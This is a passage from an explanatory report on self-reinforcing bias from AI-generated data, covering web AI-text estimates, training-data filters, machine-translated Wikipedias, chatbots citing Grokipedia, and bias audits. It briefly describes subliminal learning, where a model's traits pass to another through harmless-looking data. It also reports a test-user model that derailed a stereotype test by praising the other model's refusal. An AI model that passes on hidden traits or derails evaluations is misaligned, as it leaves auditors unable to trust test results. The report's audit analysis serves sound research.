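| Black people | 39.3% | 63.4% | 79.6% |
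| Women | 23.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8% | 57.0% | 75.5% |
| Gay people | 18.6% | 47.7% | 68.0% |

These gains look larger than most developers could expect, because the model could barely do the task before training and the test posts also came from language models. Four detectors that already worked reasonably well offer a better comparison. After extra training on PersonaHate, their F1 scores rose by an average of 8.3 points on the model-written test set but only about 0.5 points on three sets of human-written posts. They seem to have learned mainly to recognise hate speech written by models. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, benefited more widely, gaining 7 to 8 points on each human-written set.

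The PersonaHate scores by group concern the targets of hate speech, while the dialect studies concern the people who write the posts. A detector could become better at finding attacks on a group, such as Black people, and still flag too many harmless posts by members of that group.

### How close the studies come to a full loop

PersonaHate combines several steps of the loop. Zhang and colleagues based more than half of their invented speakers on forum posts selected by Perspective, an older detector. Four of the six judges were models that had also written some of the texts, and the other two were existing moderation tools. New detectors were then trained on the resulting data.

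Human annotators checked 400 texts, and their majority view matched the automated label 87% of the time, or 98% when all the annotators agreed. But voting removes errors only if the judges make different ones. If most of them mistake the same harmless phrase for an insult, the majority label will be wrong, and a check of overall agreement may not reveal the error if the phrase is rare.

The process also stopped after one pass, since the new detectors did not select or label material for a second round. None of these studies follows the complete loop in a working moderation system, and they measure individual steps in different systems, years and dialects. Malik and colleagues found that dialect had less effect on the larger and newer models they tested, which is some evidence against a steady decline.

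Model-written tests could make a decline in moderation quality harder to notice. In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write test posts, including hate speech examples for 300 targets. Such a test can cover many groups that older collections neglect, but it cannot reveal errors on forms of speech that GPT-4 Turbo does not produce.

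To observe the loop in practice, researchers would need to know which labels and examples came from models. In a 2024 Alan Turing Institute report, *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, Johansson, Bright and colleagues recommend that developers record where synthetic data came from and whether they used it to generate more synthetic data.

With such records, a platform could test each new detector on the same harmless human-written posts and compare the false alarms by dialect. If false alarms increased more when models supplied a larger share of the labels, that would be evidence of a self-reinforcing bias. People who know the dialect would need to choose the harmless posts, because other readers can easily misjudge them, as the labels in Sap and colleagues' study show.

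## Observations of the open web

The open web works as a self-consuming loop only if it contains a lot of AI text, developers train on that text, and the resulting models are more biased because of it. Several groups have estimated the amount of AI text. Evidence about training comes mainly from developers' descriptions of their own data, and researchers still have to infer the effect on later models.

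### How much of the web is AI text

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, for August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, one per site, that the archive had never saved before. They took the earliest copy of each page, kept only English text and judged the page by its longest paragraph, which had to have at least 100 words. The sample describes new sites better than new pages, because a site counts the same however many generated pages it has.

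Dolezal and colleagues detected AI text with Pangram v3, a commercial classifier that sorts text into human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. It made no errors in their tests on texts of more than 50 words. But they used only 20 human and 20 AI texts for each range of lengths, and a detector that wrongly flags 14% of human texts still has a 5% chance of classifying 20 in a row correctly. The web samples are a better check on false alarms. The detector flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it rarely mistook ordinary web prose of that time for AI text. It is unknown how much AI text it misses on real pages.

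By the first half of 2025, the detector classified up to 35% of a month's new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The AI-assisted category includes text that a person wrote and a model only edited. If a model polishes the grammar of a surgeon's biography, the details about the surgeon's gender and career still come from the human writer.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI-generated pages made up about 24% of all pages, old and new, in Common Crawl in August 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive that many developers use for training text. The estimate was based on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

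They also corrected for detector errors. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

(f − e)/(s − e).

On English pages, the study's main detector flagged about 72.5% of AI-generated pages and 4.5% of human-written ones, so if it flagged 25% of all pages, the true AI share would be about 30%. The study measured the false-positive rate on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text. The detection rate is less certain because it comes from test collections, not web pages. For languages other than English, the detection rate was only 36%, so each correctly flagged page represents almost three AI pages. A change in the detection rate since 2022 would look just like a change in the amount of AI text, so the study's narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4%) depends on an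 assumption about how much that rate could have changed. A second detector did little better than chance on English pages.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, although it uses the same archive and main detector.

| Source | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites | First half of 2025 | Up to 35% |
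| Pew Research Center | English pages published after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |

Old pages explain why Pew's two figures differ, but not why its 10% is so far below the 33% from Visokay and colleagues. Pew did not correct for missed AI text. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and using that value for e and 72.5% for s would give a corrected share of about 13%. Pew's lower rate of false alarms suggests a stricter threshold, which would also miss more AI text. Excluding very short pages may matter too. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the AI share of English pages in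 mid-2026 is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Reports of such figures often misstate what was counted. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reported that about 52% of information on the internet was AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues point out that the marketing firm Graphite, which produced the figure, had studied only new English-language articles.

### Which expected harms appeared

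Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text by checking whether a measure of each rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text.

| Expected change | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower range of ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| More cheerful writing | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
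| More false claims | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | No |
| Fewer links to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Longer text with less content | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | No |
| More uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

The negative results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With so few months of data, a correlation has to exceed about a third to be statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a moderate trend towards uniform style. The test of false claims was especially small. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight per month.

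The two positive results are statistically stronger but don't establish a cause, since anything else that rose steadily over the same three years would also correlate with the AI share. Comparing pages directly adds only a little evidence. AI pages averaged 0.70 on positive tone and other pages 0.34, but businesses may both use AI more and write more cheerfully. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but only 5.8% of .gov pages.

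Even if AI caused the whole difference in tone, that difference would not be evidence of a feedback loop. If human pages stay at 0.34 and AI pages at 0.70, a web that is 35% AI text averages 0.47 even when no model has learned from another's output. None of the study's six measures concerns gender, politics or dialect, so the study does not test whether the social biases in the retraining experiments are growing on the web.

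### From web pages to training data

Dolezal and colleagues argue that a 35% share of new sites turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into an empirical concern. But the share in training data can differ, because developers filter pages, weight some sources more than others and choose how recent the text should be.

Suppose 24% of crawled pages contain AI text, and a filter keeps 30% of these and 70% of the human-written pages. AI pages then make up 12% of the remaining pages. If the web supplies half of the training data and human-written books supply the rest, the AI share falls to 6%. But a quality filter that favors tidy prose could have the opposite effect. If it keeps 60% of the AI pages and 30% of the human-written ones, the AI share of the web text rises to 39%.

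Some developers try to keep AI text out of their training data. Microsoft (2026) stated in its technical report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 that it used no model-written text for pre-training and tried to remove AI content from the sources it collected. According to the report's appendix, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Microsoft scored pages with its own AI detector, inspected the results by hand and dropped whole domains that had a lot of AI content. This can leave AI pages from sites where most of the text is human-written. Microsoft's web data also goes no further than September 2025. If the trend that Visokay and colleagues measured is right, the AI share of the crawled web was then about 16%, not 24%.

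Models can still influence training data that excludes model-written text. According to Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, the company used synthetic data in later training stages and to judge quality when selecting the pre-training data. A bias in those quality judgements could change which human writing the next model learns from, as the filters that discarded African American English did.

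*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the clearest statement that AI text has reached a training set. According to the paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from these answers indirectly. DeepSeek presents this as a possible source of knowledge and does not measure its effect on bias.

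Ordinary filters are a poor defence against fluent AI text. The heuristic filters in *Olmo 3* (2025) check pages for banned words in the address, unusual length, repetition and language. A well-written AI article would pass all of these checks. Even nonsense sometimes gets through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of randomly generated text. A reconstruction of the filters for FineWeb, a public training corpus, kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and one such page appeared in the released corpus. The language filter had classified that page as English with a confidence of 0.985. Fluent AI articles probably pass more often, but the 3.0% is not an estimate for them.

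Developers can also use older text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses a pool of pages from before 2023, which probably contains little AI text. But an old pool lacks recent events and new writers, so it does not replace fresh human data.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

A few hundred poor articles would be a negligible share of the more than 7 million in the English Wikipedia, but 500 machine translations make up half of an edition with 1,000 articles. There may also be little other writing online in that language to dilute them.

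MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia about four years earlier and deleted almost everything in it, because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. MIT Technology Review audited the edition in Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that over two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

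These are observations, although the African figures are volunteers' estimates, not systematic counts. The "doom spiral" is an inference about later models. It assumes that translation systems learn from the bad articles, translate worse as a result, and are then used to produce the next batch of articles. Developers do train on Wikipedia, and Microsoft, for example, used its complete raw markup. But this does not show that any translation system became worse at Greenlandic, and such systems may have improved over the same period for other reasons. A direct test would be to train two systems, one with the machine-translated articles and one without, and ask fluent speakers to compare their translations.

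Translation errors are a bias only if they lean consistently in one direction, for example by always giving a job title its masculine form.

Editors can interrupt this loop, as Wehr did. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports on paid contributors whose AI translations swapped sources, added unsourced sentences or drew on unrelated material. Wikipedia editors found the errors and restricted some of the contributors. Editions with few fluent volunteers have fewer people who can catch such errors.

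### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that AI systems write and edit. Paoli (2025) reported 885,279 articles on the day after the launch, many of which cited Wikipedia. Some of Grokipedia's other sources are much less reliable. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found 34 citations of InfoWars, a conspiracy website.

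Other companies' chatbots soon began to use Grokipedia. The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, with more than a dozen questions. According to Briefly's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is getting cited by OpenAI's ChatGPT*, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on obscure historical and biographical points rather than well-documented topics. Aronova's *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia* reports that the wording taken from Grokipedia was in some cases harsher or less well verified. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* describes similar citations in tools from Google, Perplexity and Microsoft, but notes that Grokipedia was still a minor source overall.

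In these tests, one system's output became another system's input. A chatbot with web search can read a page while it answers, so a citation doesn't show that anyone trained the model on that page. A dozen or so questions are too few to estimate how often this reuse happens. Taha Yasseri, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told The Verge that citing a source like Grokipedia risks reinforcing biases and errors. A researcher could measure that risk by asking the same questions with Grokipedia blocked from the search results and comparing the answers.

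Any effect on later models would depend on what happens to Grokipedia's text. Developers can easily exclude Grokipedia itself from training data because it has a single web address, but chatbot answers based on it are much harder to find and exclude once people have pasted them into other websites.

### The missing web without AI

Researchers cannot observe what the web would have looked like over the same years without ChatGPT. Pages from before 2022 provide a baseline, but the subjects people write about have also changed since then, and Common Crawl altered its crawling policy during the period that Visokay and colleagues studied. Common Crawl's archive also leaves out apps, pages behind logins and sites that block crawlers, so it misses much of social media.

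Measuring a social bias directly would not show whether AI text caused it. If the share of men in surgeons' biographies rose with the share of AI text, the cause could be the models, a change in who becomes a surgeon, or a tendency for male surgeons to use AI more when writing about themselves. Training the same model on one crawl with and without the detected AI pages would isolate the effect of those pages, to the extent that the detector is accurate.

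Even that comparison would treat the remaining pages as if AI had not influenced them. Pew Research Center found that em dashes were about twice as frequent across web pages as in 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as frequent. AI-generated pages may account for the whole increase, or people may have picked up these habits from reading AI-generated text. If people absorbed stereotypes the same way, those stereotypes would remain in the text they wrote themselves.

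## Why generated material is hard to audit

To find out whether reuse has made a model more biased, an auditor has to compare the model with something that reuse has not affected. This is difficult when models also supplied the labels, test cases or judgements, and when nobody recorded which material came from people.

### A yardstick that moves with the model

Wyllie and colleagues found that comparing a new model with the one it replaces can hide a decline almost completely. When they treated the previous classifier's labels as the truth, their chains of image classifiers had nearly 100% accuracy and an equalized odds gap close to zero. Measured against real data, the same chains lost accuracy, and their gaps usually widened. When the image generators also formed a chain, comparing each round with the previous one also misrepresented the mix of groups and classes.

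Small losses can produce this effect. Suppose a human-labelled collection contains biographies of 1,000 female and 1,000 male nurses. Each new model recognises 99% of the female nurses that the previous one recognised, but only 97% of the male ones, and any nurse missed by one model is also missed by all later models.

| Round | Gap when the previous model's labels count as true | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised | Gap by the human labels |
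|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 2 points | 95.1% | 85.9% | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 2 points | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 points |
| 20 | 2 points | 81.8% | 54.4% | 27.4 points |

The first comparison gives the same reassuring result every time, although the last model misses almost half of the male nurses. In practice the decline would probably be slower, since a later model can recover some of the nurses that an earlier one missed.

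The remedy is a human reference set, data known to come from people before the loop began and set aside to measure drift. Belgodere, Dognin and colleagues (2023) designed an audit on this principle in *Auditing and Generating Synthetic Data with Controllable Trust Trade-offs*. The auditor trains a classifier on synthetic data, then measures its accuracy and fairness on real records that the generator never saw. The audit also scores privacy, robustness and resemblance to the real data, and combines the five scores in a weighted geometric mean.

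A combined score can hide a fairness problem. With equal weights, a dataset that scores 0.4 on fairness and 0.9 on everything else gets 0.77, more than a dataset that scores 0.75 on everything. Some of the example weightings in the paper leave fairness out. An auditor looking for bias should therefore report the fairness score separately.

A reference set is also hardest to build where it is most needed. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe how developers often generate data about a group because they have few real examples of it, but without real examples they can't tell whether the generated ones helped. Testing needs less data than training, though, so a few hundred real examples may be enough to check a model that needs thousands to learn.

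A test on a few hundred examples can reveal a large gap between groups but not a slow drift. If a model recognises about 85% of nurses among both women and men, testing it on 200 nurses of each sex measures the gap between the two rates to within about 7 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 of each.

A method called prediction-powered inference can make a small number of human labels go further. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of a model's biographies are stereotyped. An automated judge flags 12% of a random sample of 10,000. People read another 400 and find that 20% are stereotyped, but the judge flags only 13% of those 400. The auditor adds the difference to the judge's figure for the large sample:

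12% + (20% − 13%) = 19%.

If, of the 400, people flagged 9% that the judge missed and the judge flagged 2% that people did not, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the human labels alone. The correction's main benefit is removing the judge's bias. The gain in precision is modest, and would be larger if the judge agreed with people more often. According to Kulynych and colleagues, the method works for averages and some other statistics, but research on equivalent guarantees for entirely synthetic records has only recently begun.

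None of this corrects for bias in the human labels, such as the over-flagging of African American English. A reference set also goes out of date as occupations and language change. The auditor can add new material, but only after confirming that people produced it.

### Choices that nobody records

The prompts, categories and filters behind a synthetic dataset can each introduce bias, so an auditor needs to know what they were. In interviews with Kapania and colleagues, 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts described work in which this information is often missing. Few practitioners prioritized documentation, and some thought the code or the prompts were documentation enough. One said that several attempts to document synthetic data better had failed because the team worked too fast. Practitioners also tended to choose a generator because it was new or readily available, without testing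 whether it suited the task.

The practitioners' checks were mostly informal. One looked at examples every few weeks. Another's team measured quality by the generating model's own confidence and trusted outputs that scored above 90%, so the check wasn't independent of the model. A third measured diversity by calling the generator a thousand times and counting repeated outputs. That method would find no repeats in a thousand differently worded biographies of surgeons, even if every surgeon were male.

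Even an obvious fault could be hard to trace. One practitioner wanted test prompts that reflected a range of social and cultural identities, but all the responses were about tacos. The cause was a single example in the prompt that happened to mention Mexican food. The team noticed because the result was absurd, but a slight lean towards one group would have looked normal. A practitioner who had a model generate synonyms for test prompts admitted not knowing whether any of them had become political or racist.

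So few interviews can't show how common each habit is, but the problem extends beyond companies with tight deadlines. In *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data*, Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues examined 52 research papers that describe how to generate synthetic text. Of these, 25 used the word "diverse" or "diversity", but only one started from the needs of specific users, who were shoppers with limited English who misspelled their searches. Researchers often reused existing datasets without considering their original purpose or biases. They had no consistent standards when they asked people to evaluate the results.

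Better records would help, but even a well-documented dataset is reliable only for certain uses. Kulynych and colleagues argue that a synthetic copy of a private dataset is suitable when its makers know in advance which few analyses it must support and use a method that guarantees those results. For the 2020 census, for example, the US Census Bureau added random noise to protect people's privacy while preserving a chosen set of statistics, including the population counts used to draw electoral districts. For other analyses, a finding from synthetic data may reflect the real data, but the user can't tell, a situation Kulynych and colleagues call "epistemic limbo".

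An audit can easily miss bias between groups. A common check takes each pair of columns and compares how they are related in the real and synthetic tables. Suppose an employer has 100 female nurses, 100 male nurses, 100 female surgeons and 100 male surgeons, and the table shows how many were promoted.

| Group | Promoted in the real data | Promoted in the synthetic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 60 | 50 |
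| Male nurses | 40 | 50 |
| Female surgeons | 40 | 50 |
| Male surgeons | 60 | 50 |

In both versions, half of the women, half of the men, half of the nurses and half of the surgeons were promoted. Every pairwise comparison matches, but the copy has erased a 20-point gap between women's and men's promotion rates in each occupation. An outside auditor who received only the copy would conclude that promotion was fair.

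The employer could preserve three-way comparisons in the synthetic copy too, but an attacker who can get accurate answers to too many questions from a dataset can combine them to reconstruct individual people's records. No synthetic copy can therefore guarantee both privacy and a valid answer to every question an auditor might later ask. For an open-ended audit, controlled access to the real data is safer.

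### Tests that are themselves synthetic

Whether a test represents a group depends on where its examples came from as well as how many there are. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) use the term "diversity-washing" for synthetic data that only superficially addresses criticism of a dataset's representation. Their main example is an evaluation of facial recognition software, for which one of them had built synthetic test sets.

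The evaluator needed kinds of faces that existing collections lacked, so they used commercial software from Synthesis AI that let users set characteristics such as age, race, hair and lighting. In a first trial, they asked for race to vary at random. The resulting set had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were white. The software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. A developer who assumed that race varied at random could have tested a system on this set and reported good results for everyone.

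More faces do not necessarily make a synthetic test set more reliable. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 faces built from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. If the software used every scan equally often, those 30 would produce about 5,900 faces. Suppose a recognition system is right for 90% of them. If the faces were independent, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point. But if all faces from the same scan succeed or fail together, the test effectively has only 30 cases, and the margin is about 11 points. The actual margin is probably somewhere in between, because changes in hair, expression and clothing add some variety. An auditor should therefore ask how many real people a synthetic test set is based on. Whitney and Norman's examples are evidence of a risk, but they did not measure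 how far such data distorts a system's results.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents. The original respondents were 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and change in their organisations. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, including gender, education and job role, and answered in their place.

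On a scale where 1 means perfect similarity to the full human sample, the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89 and the best model's answers scored 0.81. A simple statistical method with no language model scored 0.82. The researchers had fitted it only to the other 163 employees, and it reproduced the spread of the answers and the correlations between them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked for demographic effects by changing one detail in each profile and having the models answer again. The table shows the average size of the effects in human standard deviations.

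| Detail changed | Shift in the models' answers | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial or other role | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Higher or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | No reliable difference |

They warn that a fairness audit based on such respondents could certify a system as free of bias using data that have demographic effects of their own. Their gender result only weakly supports this warning. The effect is small, and with about 63 men in the sample, the survey could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so it can't rule out that real men and women differ by 0.06. The education comparison is also uncertain, because only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education.

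The models also avoided extreme answers, which is a more serious problem for auditors. A typical model's answers to a question varied about half as much as people's. Suppose a workplace tool flags anyone who scores more than 1.5 standard deviations below the human average. If scores follow a bell curve, it flags about 67 of every 1,000 real employees. With half the spread, it would flag only about 1 of every 1,000 synthetic ones. A test on 1,000 synthetic employees would then have too few flagged cases to compare men with women, so it would miss even a large bias in who gets flagged.

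The lack of realism also made predictions worse. A formula fitted to part of the human sample explained 28% of the variation in self-rated performance among the rest. When the researchers fitted the same formula to synthetic answers, it did worse for 20 of the 37 models than predicting the average for everyone. Averaging the models' answers gave a score of 0.56, lower than any individual model's, because it removed the differences between people but kept the errors the models shared.

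The models usually reproduced the direction of the main relationships in the survey, which may be enough for a pilot study. For a fairness audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend changing one demographic detail at a time and comparing the effect with the corresponding difference between real people. This requires a human sample large enough to measure that difference.

Models that play users can also derail a test. Kapania and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who tried to use one model to test whether another would produce stereotypes. When the second model refused, the first praised it for refusing. A dashboard that counted only harmful answers might have recorded the derailed test as a success.

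### Effects that are invisible in the data

An auditor with complete access to a synthetic dataset could still miss its effect on a model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a model's traits can pass to another model through training data that look harmless. Removing biased sentences therefore does not guarantee that the next model will be free of the bias.

In practice, auditors can test the trained model as well as the data, and compare the model with a control trained on human text, as some retraining experiments did. This requires a second training run and finds only the biases that the test covers. The comparison can show that the data changed the model, but not which examples were responsible.

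### What provenance tools can restore

Auditing generated material depends largely on provenance, the record of where material came from and what happened to it. A watermark puts part of that record into the material itself. In one common type for text, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can then count how many tokens come from the favoured half.

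Ordinary text takes about 50% of its tokens from the favoured half of the vocabulary. Suppose watermarked text takes 60%. A passage of 200 tokens then contains about 120 favoured tokens, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance. A passage of 20 tokens contains about 12 instead of 10, which could easily be chance. Rewriting also weakens the signal. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens, the expected count falls to about 110, or 1.4 standard deviations above chance.

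A watermark can provide good evidence that a long, lightly edited text came from a particular provider's system. Its absence proves little, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one, or translation may have removed it. A one-word label such as "nurse" is too short to carry a watermark, so watermarks can't identify the model-written labels in a training set. A watermark also doesn't reveal the prompt or filter that introduced a bias.

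Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be reliable and robust as far as technically feasible, and the Act provides for codes of practice on detection and labelling. The requirement began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market.

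If providers comply and the marks survive, developers will more easily keep new AI text out of a training set or measure how much of the set it makes up. But the marking duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, so much AI-assisted writing may remain unmarked. Developers also can't use the rule to identify generated text that people had already published without a mark, and an output can be marked without anyone checking it for bias.

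Dataset records can preserve information that a watermark can't, if developers create them when they generate the data. Kapania and colleagues suggest recording the prompts, the settings, later changes to the output and the reasons for choosing the model. They also ask how to record rejected examples, which an auditor could use to check whether a filter removed one group more often than another. Public summaries such as Microsoft's for MAI-Thinking-1 are much less detailed, and an outsider couldn't trace a bias to its source from them alone.

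Missing records can also obstruct law enforcement. In settlements over deceptive data collection, the US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete both the data and the models trained on it. Whitney and Norman point out that this depends on internal records connecting the original data to each model. If a company uses photographs to generate new faces and then trains a model on those faces, the connection is harder to trace. The regulator also needs a way to verify that the company has deleted everything. Their argument is based on how enforcement works, not on a documented case in which synthetic data prevented it.

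If data loses its provenance, the human reference sets could eventually be affected too. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe how this might happen with surveys. Someone publishes synthetic answers as if they were human, and later models train on them. If the same answers also enter the "human" data that researchers use for comparison, the models will seem more realistic than they are. A table of answers from 1 to 5 contains no prose that could reveal an AI style, so researchers would need records from the original survey to show that real people gave those answers.
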